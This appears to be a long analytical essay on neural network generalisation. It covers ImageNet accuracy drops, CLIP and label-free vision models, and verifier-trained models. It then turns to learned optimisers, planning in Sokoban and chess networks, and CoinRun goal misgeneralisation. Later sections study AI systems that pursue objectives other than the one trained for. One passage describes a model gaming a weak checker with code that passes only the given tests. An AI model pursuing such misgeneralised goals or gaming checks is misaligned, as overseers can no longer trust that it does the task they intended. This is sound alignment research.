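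Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). With only about ten crowdworkers per picture, each measured frequency is partly luck. The new Flickr pictures were worse matches on average than ImageNet's, which had already passed a filter, so a high frequency for a Flickr picture was more likely to be luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look two-headed, but about half will land tails on the next flip.

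When Engstrom and colleagues showed every picture to 40 new crowdworkers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, so the new pictures were harder to match to their labels. They estimate that this difference accounts for 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

Part of the drop could also come from pictures that show several things, because only the recorded label usually counts as correct. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, reviewed every answer that 72 classifiers gave on about 40,000 pictures from the old and new test sets, and accepted any class that fitted the picture. Five of the researchers also learned the 1,000 classes and labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, which took each of them about 36 hours.

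| Participant | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best classifier, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The classifiers still lost between 5 and 8 points, while none of the people lost more than one. The people mostly misidentified animals. Of the ten pictures that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

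Each of these figures is uncertain by a point or two. Three of the five people had reviewed the test pictures some months earlier, but scores were just as stable for the two who hadn't. All five had practised on ImageNet pictures with feedback from ImageNet's labels, so learning from those labels doesn't have to cause a drop. They had also spent their lives looking at things outside ImageNet, which no classifier in the comparison had done.

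Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much more of the drop to pictures with multiple valid labels. By their count, about 48% of the pictures in the new test set have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original. They tested 315 classifiers and found drops of 6 to 14 points on the usual score. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point. On a stricter score, which checks whether a classifier's top few answers cover all the valid labels, the drops ranged from 0 to 6 points.

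The weakness of this comparison is that the two sets of labels came from different projects. Beyer and colleagues collected the labels for the original test set, while those for the new set come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the second project accepted extra labels more freely, that alone would raise scores on the new pictures. Anzaku and colleagues themselves report that Shankar's team, working to one standard, found several valid labels on 30.0% of a sample from the original set and 34.4% of a sample from the new one, a much smaller difference than 16% against 48%.

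A drop of a few points is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the original 12 points. The corrections for luck and for extra labels may overlap, so they can't just be added.

### Effective robustness

More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted data too, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method helps with the shift itself. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one classifier scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

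Their solution is to measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. For each level of accuracy on the ordinary test, β gives the accuracy that standard classifiers reach on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fit a slightly curved β, but the straight line from the rebuilt test set is adequate for an example.

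OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares the model with ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Both score 76.2% on the original test set, so the line gives a predicted score of 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on the new one. ResNet-101 scores 64.3%, so its effective robustness is about −0.1 points. CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 5.7 points.

Gains of that size were new. Taori and colleagues had tested 204 classifiers, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, for example by training them on repainted pictures so that they relied less on texture. Most of these methods helped little or not at all when the test pictures came from a new source. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural changes.

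Effective robustness alone can also be misleading. Adversarially trained classifiers came out 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames, where ordinary classifiers often change their answer between two frames that look the same. But adversarial training also lowered accuracy overall, and these classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary versions of the same network. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference, which they call relative robustness.

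Among accurate classifiers, the main exceptions had trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above it. The first used the same kind of human label, applied to more kinds of picture. But more data did not guarantee a gain. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million pictures from Google, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was slightly below it.

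### Captions or pictures

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes each picture's numbers more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts in the batch. To use CLIP as a classifier, researchers write a description for each class, such as "a photo of a wolf", and pick the one whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Used this way, CLIP needs none of ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

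The improvement over ResNet-101 was much larger on test sets that looked less like ImageNet.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test set | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions and surroundings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP's captions may explain why it generalises better than earlier classifiers, but it also differed from them in other ways, including its training images and its loss. A caption can mention the snow, the fence and the wolf's pose, whereas an ImageNet label records only "wolf". An explanation based on captions would fit a version of the label view in which classifiers generalise badly because their labels contain so little information.

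Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated these causes. They recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures, then trained one model on these captions and another on the class labels, using the same pictures. On most of the shifted test sets, the two models lay on roughly the same line, so training on captions had brought no extra robustness.

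They also initialised the caption model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This made the model more accurate, but no more robust than expected for its accuracy.

In the opposite experiment, they kept the broad set of pictures and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone to recognise when two altered copies came from the same picture. They then gave it class labels by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. Only 11% of the pictures got a label this way, and the network never received the rest of the text.

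| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then simple class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also ruled out CLIP's type of loss as the cause of the gain, because networks trained with similar losses on ImageNet pictures stayed close to the ordinary line. Changing the wording of the class descriptions didn't explain the gain either. The variety of the pictures was the remaining explanation. The captions had helped indirectly, by letting researchers use a very broad collection without paying anyone to sort it into classes.

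Robustness barely changed when the pictures stayed the same and only the kind of label differed, but changing the pictures had a large effect. That is hard to explain if failures on unfamiliar data come from the labels. However, the text contained the class name for 94% of the pictures in the first experiment, so the captions and labels overlapped substantially. The caption model also reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, and comparing it with far better models assumes that the line holds over the whole range of accuracy.

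Later comparisons support the conclusion. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on any of several broad web collections were robust to these shifts, while those trained on ImageNet's pictures with captions were not. Further training on ImageNet's labels reduced the robust models' advantage but didn't eliminate it. That training also used a narrower set of pictures, so this doesn't show that the labels caused the loss.

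*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models except on natural shifts. Training on a broad collection of photographs apparently prepares a network better for other photographs and drawings than for computer-generated changes to images.

### Whether the web already contains the new cases

CLIP may have done well on the shifted test sets because they differed little from its training data. It was trained on 400 million pictures from the web, including many sketches, so a sketch of a wolf is much less unfamiliar to it than to a network trained only on photographs.

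Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training pictures resemble the test pictures, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* From LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions, they removed the pictures most like the test pictures, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining data did worse on some test sets, but their overall performance stayed high. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore couldn't explain most of the gain from training on LAION.

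But removing only the images that closely resembled a test picture left plenty of sketches and paintings in the training data. In their 2024 paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles instead. They built one training set of natural photographs only and another of drawings, paintings and similar pictures. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did far worse on drawings than models whose training data included some drawings. The researchers concluded that web-scale training makes models seem better at generalising to new domains than they are.

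The two results are compatible. A network that has seen many photographs of wolves and many sketches of other things may recognise a sketch of a wolf without having seen a similar one. This generalisation is useful and goes beyond looking up a stored answer, but it still depends on the training data containing sketches.

Models also tend to perform better on things that appear more often in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five collections of captioned pictures and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the count. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of an animal adds five points of accuracy, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about another five. Rare things therefore stay difficult even in enormous collections.

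Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) give a general account of this pattern in *Direct Fit to Nature*, arguing that both brains and artificial networks learn by "direct fit". With a huge number of adjustable connections and dense enough examples, a network can fit the examples and interpolate between them without finding the simple rule that produced them. For example, a network trained on many points of a wave between 0 and 10 will be accurate at 3.7 and probably useless at 20. If the training points instead run from 0 to 100, the network can interpolate at 20 too, although it still hasn't learned the formula for the wave.

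On this account, broad data lets networks interpolate in cases that used to need extrapolation, but it doesn't teach them to extrapolate. Chollet similarly describes a surface fitted to training points, but Hasson and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion because they think evolution and everyday experience also work this way.

Direct fit and the label view both predict that networks fail far from their training data, but direct fit attributes the failure to where the examples lie, not to who labelled them. This is consistent with the caption results, because both of Fang and colleagues' ImageNet models were trained on pictures with the same gaps. It fits less well with the first pruning experiment, unless "interpolation" includes combining a familiar animal with a familiar style, and a definition that broad makes it hard to say what would count as extrapolation.

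### Vision models trained without labels

Captions are still human descriptions, so one can still argue that CLIP only learned from human labels, in the form of 400 million looser ones. The next step is to train on images without any text.

DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on about 1.7 billion images without captions or class labels. A student network receives parts of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives other or larger parts of it. The student also learns to predict the teacher's representations of regions hidden from the student. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. This is distillation in the technical sense, but the teacher starts with random parameters and no person supplies any of its outputs.

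The finished network converts each picture into a set of numbers, without assigning it a label. To measure how useful these numbers are, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on them with ImageNet's labels. With this classifier, DINOv3 correctly labels about 88% of the original test pictures, close to the best models trained on captions. It outperforms those models on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as outlining objects or judging depth.

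Differences in training data could still explain how label-free models compare with models trained on captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed that difference by training both kinds of model on the same two billion web pictures. The label-free models improved more with size, and the larger ones matched CLIP on a wide range of tests, including questions about what a picture shows. Even reading text in pictures did not require training on captions.

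These results are strong evidence against the narrow version of the label view, on which training without annotators should produce nothing useful. The linear classifier does use labels at the end, to learn which region of the representation people call "wolf". But it can only draw flat boundaries through existing features, so the network must have separated wolves from most other things before the labels were introduced.

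People still shaped the training data. They took the photographs, usually with the subject in view, and Meta's researchers chose which ones to train on, partly by looking for pictures similar to those in existing datasets. Counting these choices as labels would again widen the claim to cover what people recorded, not only what they judged.

### New distortions and new objects

Testing such models on unfamiliar pictures is now difficult, because web collections contain most of the blurring, noise and compression used in older tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six artificial distortions that its designers expected even web-scale data to lack. They also tested people on the same pictures in a laboratory. Many models, including the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini, had great difficulty, but the best vision models matched or outperformed the best human participants.

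In earlier tests with distorted pictures, people had usually done much better than networks, so these results count against the view that networks always fail where nobody has supplied judgements. They don't overturn the comparison on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which measured how far accuracy drops between two ordinary sets of photographs. A model can recognise distorted pictures better than people do and still lose more accuracy than they do when the photographs come from a new source.

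Another way to make the comparison fair is to teach people and networks the same new objects. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, used a program that imitates the growth and evolution of organisms to produce three families of three-dimensional shapes. People and networks learned to tell the families apart by going through the same 36 pictures six times, with feedback after each answer. After each round, they took a test on 51 new pictures without feedback. The six networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for people's experience of other objects.

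The networks needed no more examples than the people did. By the end, people sorted 75% of the test pictures correctly. At their best, three older networks averaged 75% and three newer ones 83%. But the people did about as well on new pictures as on the ones they were learning from, while the networks' test accuracy trailed behind their training accuracy. Huber and colleagues measure this "generalisation lag" as an average over the set E of rounds in which learning took place:

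ΔG = (1/|E|) Σ (training accuracy − test accuracy)

The lag was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, for people and ranged from 0.048 to 0.256 for the networks. It was not consistently smaller in larger networks or in those with higher ImageNet accuracy.

Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training pictures and only later generalise from them. But the networks' larger gap between training and test accuracy might also mean that they were better at memorising the 36 training pictures. They classified 92% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 79% for people, which widens the gap even when the networks match people's test accuracy. The human figures also exclude five of the twelve participants, one who seemed to know the categories from the start and four who showed no clear sign of learning.

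The labels in this experiment recorded which ancestor each shape had descended from in the program. They were all correct and involved no human judgement, but the networks still lagged, so the lag can't come from copying people's opinions.

### Answers that a machine can check

Training has moved furthest from human labels in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. Suppose a language model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The program that checks its answer only has to multiply. The programmer needn't know that the numbers are 83 and 97, and for a much larger product perhaps nobody would know the answer.

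In training of this kind, the model makes many attempts at each problem and a checker marks every attempt 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. For a problem x, the quantity to increase is the chance of passing:

J = Σ_y p(y | x) · V(x, y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and V(x, y) is the checker's mark. Cross-entropy loss needs a recorded answer for each example, so a mistake in that answer becomes part of the target. This formula contains no recorded answer, so a correct proof that no mathematician has thought of gets the same mark as a proof from a textbook.

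People still exercise judgement when they choose the problems and write the checker. But the checker is a rule, and a rule can have consequences that its author never worked out. For example, a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still be unable to tell which positions are won. Calling V(x, y) a human label would mean counting every consequence of a rule people wrote as a human judgement, including consequences that nobody knows.

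The model learns nothing from this method if all its attempts fail, because every mark is 0. It must therefore already be able to succeed occasionally, and that ability usually comes from earlier training on human text. A weak checker also lets the model take shortcuts. If a program has to pass five tests, a model can get full marks with code that handles only those five inputs. Proof assistants such as Lean are much stricter, because they check every step of a formal proof. People then only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

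A case from October 2026 shows how far such systems can go beyond what people had judged. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every possibility takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method would still take exponential time in the worst case, growing at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed positive number c.

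OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in work released on 26 October, The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The "2^o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. A stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, and many results about the difficulty of other problems no longer have support because they assumed one of the two versions. The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential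 and still not run in polynomial time.

This refutes the general claim that a neural network can't go beyond human judgements. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for years, and a system that only passed on their views would have repeated it. Averaging can't explain the result either. It let chess models outplay the people they imitated by removing scattered mistakes, but averaging the views of people who relied on the hypothesis could not have produced a disproof of it.

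The model very likely learned its mathematics from human writing, as human mathematicians do, and a defender of the label view can still point this out. The case doesn't show how much each part of the system contributed. The knowledge could have come mainly from text, from training on checked answers, or from a long search that discarded failed attempts.

The proof also doesn't show how an image classifier will behave in a new country. A classifier trained on labelled photographs gives one answer to each picture, without searching through possibilities or testing its answer. Lean can check a proof however little it resembles earlier ones, but no program can check the answer "wolf" in the same way, because that would take a better classifier or a DNA sample from the animal. Engineers can test the animals they have found, but the network still has to generalise from those to the ones they haven't.

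## Whether a trained network is itself a goal-seeking optimiser

Training optimises a network for a score, but the trained network itself pursues a goal only if it is a learned optimiser, meaning that it compares options against some objective when it runs. Whether it does this affects how we should expect it to behave on inputs unlike its training data, because a system that pursues a goal can go wrong there while remaining highly capable.

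### What a network might be pursuing

Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, give the answer closest to the label view. They argue that approximating the training function "becomes the actual goal of the system", and that solving the problem people had in mind is a side effect. They compare networks to pigeons conditioned to "diagnose" breast cancer, which met the experimenters' standard without any concept of illness. Bikić and Mukherjee also argue that nothing inside a network has to mirror the world, since training keeps whatever parameters fit.

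One of their own examples counts against the first claim. Someone who is silent in a cemetery may be following a rule about reverence, or may just have a sore throat. So behaviour that fits a rule doesn't show that the rule guides it, and the same is true of a network whose outputs fit the training function. A network's structure sometimes mirrors the world, though it need not. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves followed the edited board.

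In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition, although its designer optimised it to keep water in. They say that image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, although training selects them for low error.

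If training does produce an optimiser, its objective may differ from the one engineers trained it on. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. An agent that seeks red things would score as well as one that seeks doors, and the two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the network need not come to seek reward. The simplest form of reinforcement learning shows why:

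change in parameters ∝ R · ∇ log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, the gradient ∇ shows how to change the weights to raise that probability, and R is the reward that followed. R sets the size and direction of the weight change, but the network doesn't receive R as an input. If running right always leads to a coin, the reward strengthens both "run right" and "approach the coin".

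### Whether training favours inner search

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search mainly where a network faces many different situations. Let N be the number of situations, each needing its own solution, and let P be the total optimising work that training can do, in bits. One bit halves the set of remaining options. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that does x bits of work whenever the network runs, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

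(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which raises the total from 50 bits to 50.5. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which raises the total from 5 bits to 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They thought most networks at the time were collections of finely tuned rules of thumb, since engineers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

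They also argue from compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that searches for a route through any maze can be much shorter than a list of the right turns for every maze. A 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replies that a short program can take a very long time to run. The network that gradient descent adjusts has a fixed number of steps and amount of memory. Search uses some of both, leaving less for better rules of thumb.

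The post allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. It counts something as search only if it evaluates many candidates, so it doesn't rule out simpler kinds of goal-directed control, like a thermostat's. One commenter objected that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and that this is search too. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "search" means, so it is more useful to examine what particular networks do.

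### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move does. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

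Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes on the 32 numbers at one square to predict which way the player would next push a box off that square, or "never" if this wouldn't happen again. Other probes predicted how the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes that read the board directly. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

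To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers edited them. A linear probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer, so adding that list to a square's activity g pushes the network towards that answer:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. Without intervention, the network used the short route. They added "never" to the squares on the short route and an arrow towards the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

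| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, with random edits | Box takes long route | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely between sets, but the average difference was large at every layer. The network therefore uses the plan that the probes detect.

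A network can have a plan without searching for one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, evaluating where they lead and choosing the best. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. But they found no sign that it scored competing plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

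*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reached a different conclusion by examining the weights. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

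The routes start as high numbers next to boxes and targets. At each step of the computation, the weights copy these numbers to neighbouring squares, extending the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the last part of a dead end and lets an alternative route grow. Where two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

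Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. In one level, the researchers made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In another, they removed the connections through which two routes suppressed each other, and both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but strengthening the route-extending weights by 40% allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 grid.

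The 2025 paper concludes that this network is a learned optimiser with a goal. The network tries out routes and drops bad ones, which a store of copied answers could not do. It is less clear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it has no separate objective for scoring finished plans. The same numbers represent the plan and roughly measure how good it is.

The network is also a small example of the difference between reward and goal. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the route channels don't record a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

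### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, to test whether the network represented the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

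The researchers changed a detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and recorded the network's activity on the altered position. They then copied this activity, one square at a time, into the network as it processed the original position. Copying it at the square where the later move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a probability of 50%, for example, to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less. A simple probe also identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained network.

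Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares needed for one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

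But look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still represented the winning continuation, but the last layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one. Pushing the network's activity away from safe play recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

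The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. If the network always picked the move with the best estimated outcome, it would have solved those puzzles. It seems to combine look-ahead with habits that suit most positions. Finding search inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the search controls its behaviour.

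### What carries over to an image classifier

The chess network was trained much like a classifier. For each position, the target was the fraction of its search that a search program had spent on each move, and training minimised the cross-entropy between this target and the network's move probabilities. The target described only the next move, yet the network learned to represent later moves. Training on labels can therefore produce look-ahead, at least when the labels come from a search and looking ahead helps to predict them.

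An image classifier has much less use for learned search than a game-playing network does. It takes no actions, its answer doesn't affect the next image, and it normally has no memory of earlier images. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory and varied tasks to favour learned search. The Sokoban and chess results are not evidence that classifiers plan or have goals.

A classifier that scores 1,000 classes and picks the highest-scoring one is comparing options, but its logit for "wolf" doesn't estimate what would follow from answering "wolf". If picking the largest of several numbers were enough to make something an optimiser, the term would cover very simple devices. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. To show that a classifier is an optimiser in an interesting sense, researchers would have to find candidate interpretations of an image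 inside it, along with a standard for choosing between them, and then show that changing the standard changes the answer to match.

### Measuring goal-directedness

The internals of most networks are harder to analyse than those of the Sokoban player, so some researchers try to detect goals from behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a measure, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, of how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is maximising some quantity. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese scores highly for the goal of reaching cheese, while one that wanders at random scores zero. Everitt and colleagues first measure what an agent can do, so that they don't mistake inability for a lack of motivation.

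Rajcic and Søgaard object that the results depend on how the observer describes the situation. If every direction leads the mouse into a black hole, wandering at random is an optimal way of reaching it. Whether the mouse then counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the observer models its choices. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation can become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

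They are right that any measure needs a description of the goal. But observers can test competing descriptions. Swapping the cheese for another piece tests whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese, and giving it a different food helps to test whether it wants food in general. These tests rule out some descriptions without giving a final list of what the mouse wants, and most scientific tests do no more than that.

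It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent lacks a goal or is acting on a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open language model, had to move through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

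When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games.

They also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. Some of these matches will be due to chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good. The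 real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probe captured only part of what the model used.

Unlike the Sokoban studies, this study did not establish that the model acts on the information the probes detected. Changing the model's activity in one layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect on its moves. Only changing every layer at once affected them, and only at certain positions in the text. The goal came from the prompt, so the study is evidence that a language model can pursue a goal it has been given, but it provides little evidence about whether training gave the model a goal of its own.

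### An agent that runs past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that varied in almost every way, except that the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was then placed at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

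The score alone can hide the problem by making the agent look partly successful. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent also ran straight past coins that were not in its way.

"Run to the end" could mean several things, such as going right or going to the final wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to that estimate, although training had rewarded the coin. This is strong evidence for Turner's distinction between reward and goal, and it shows how changing one thing at a time can narrow down the description of a goal.

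The reward was correct in every training level, so the agent didn't copy a human mistake. It had learned a shortcut, which more varied training data largely removed. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere.

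None of this shows that the agent is a learned optimiser. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour without the agent comparing plans internally. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisation.

### Telling a wrong goal from an arbitrary answer

A classifier that labels static as an animal and the CoinRun agent both look competent while being wrong, but their failures have little in common. In an unfamiliar level, the agent does many things right, all in pursuit of the same wrong goal. The classifier gives a single answer, and it takes no further steps that depend on whether that answer makes sense. Its confidence comes from softmax and from the features activated by an image that a search found.

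Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for agents. It compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment. On one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward R. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed set of responses d with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · p(d)

The experiment used an agent that had learned to reach a fixed goal square in a small grid. The two middle columns give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

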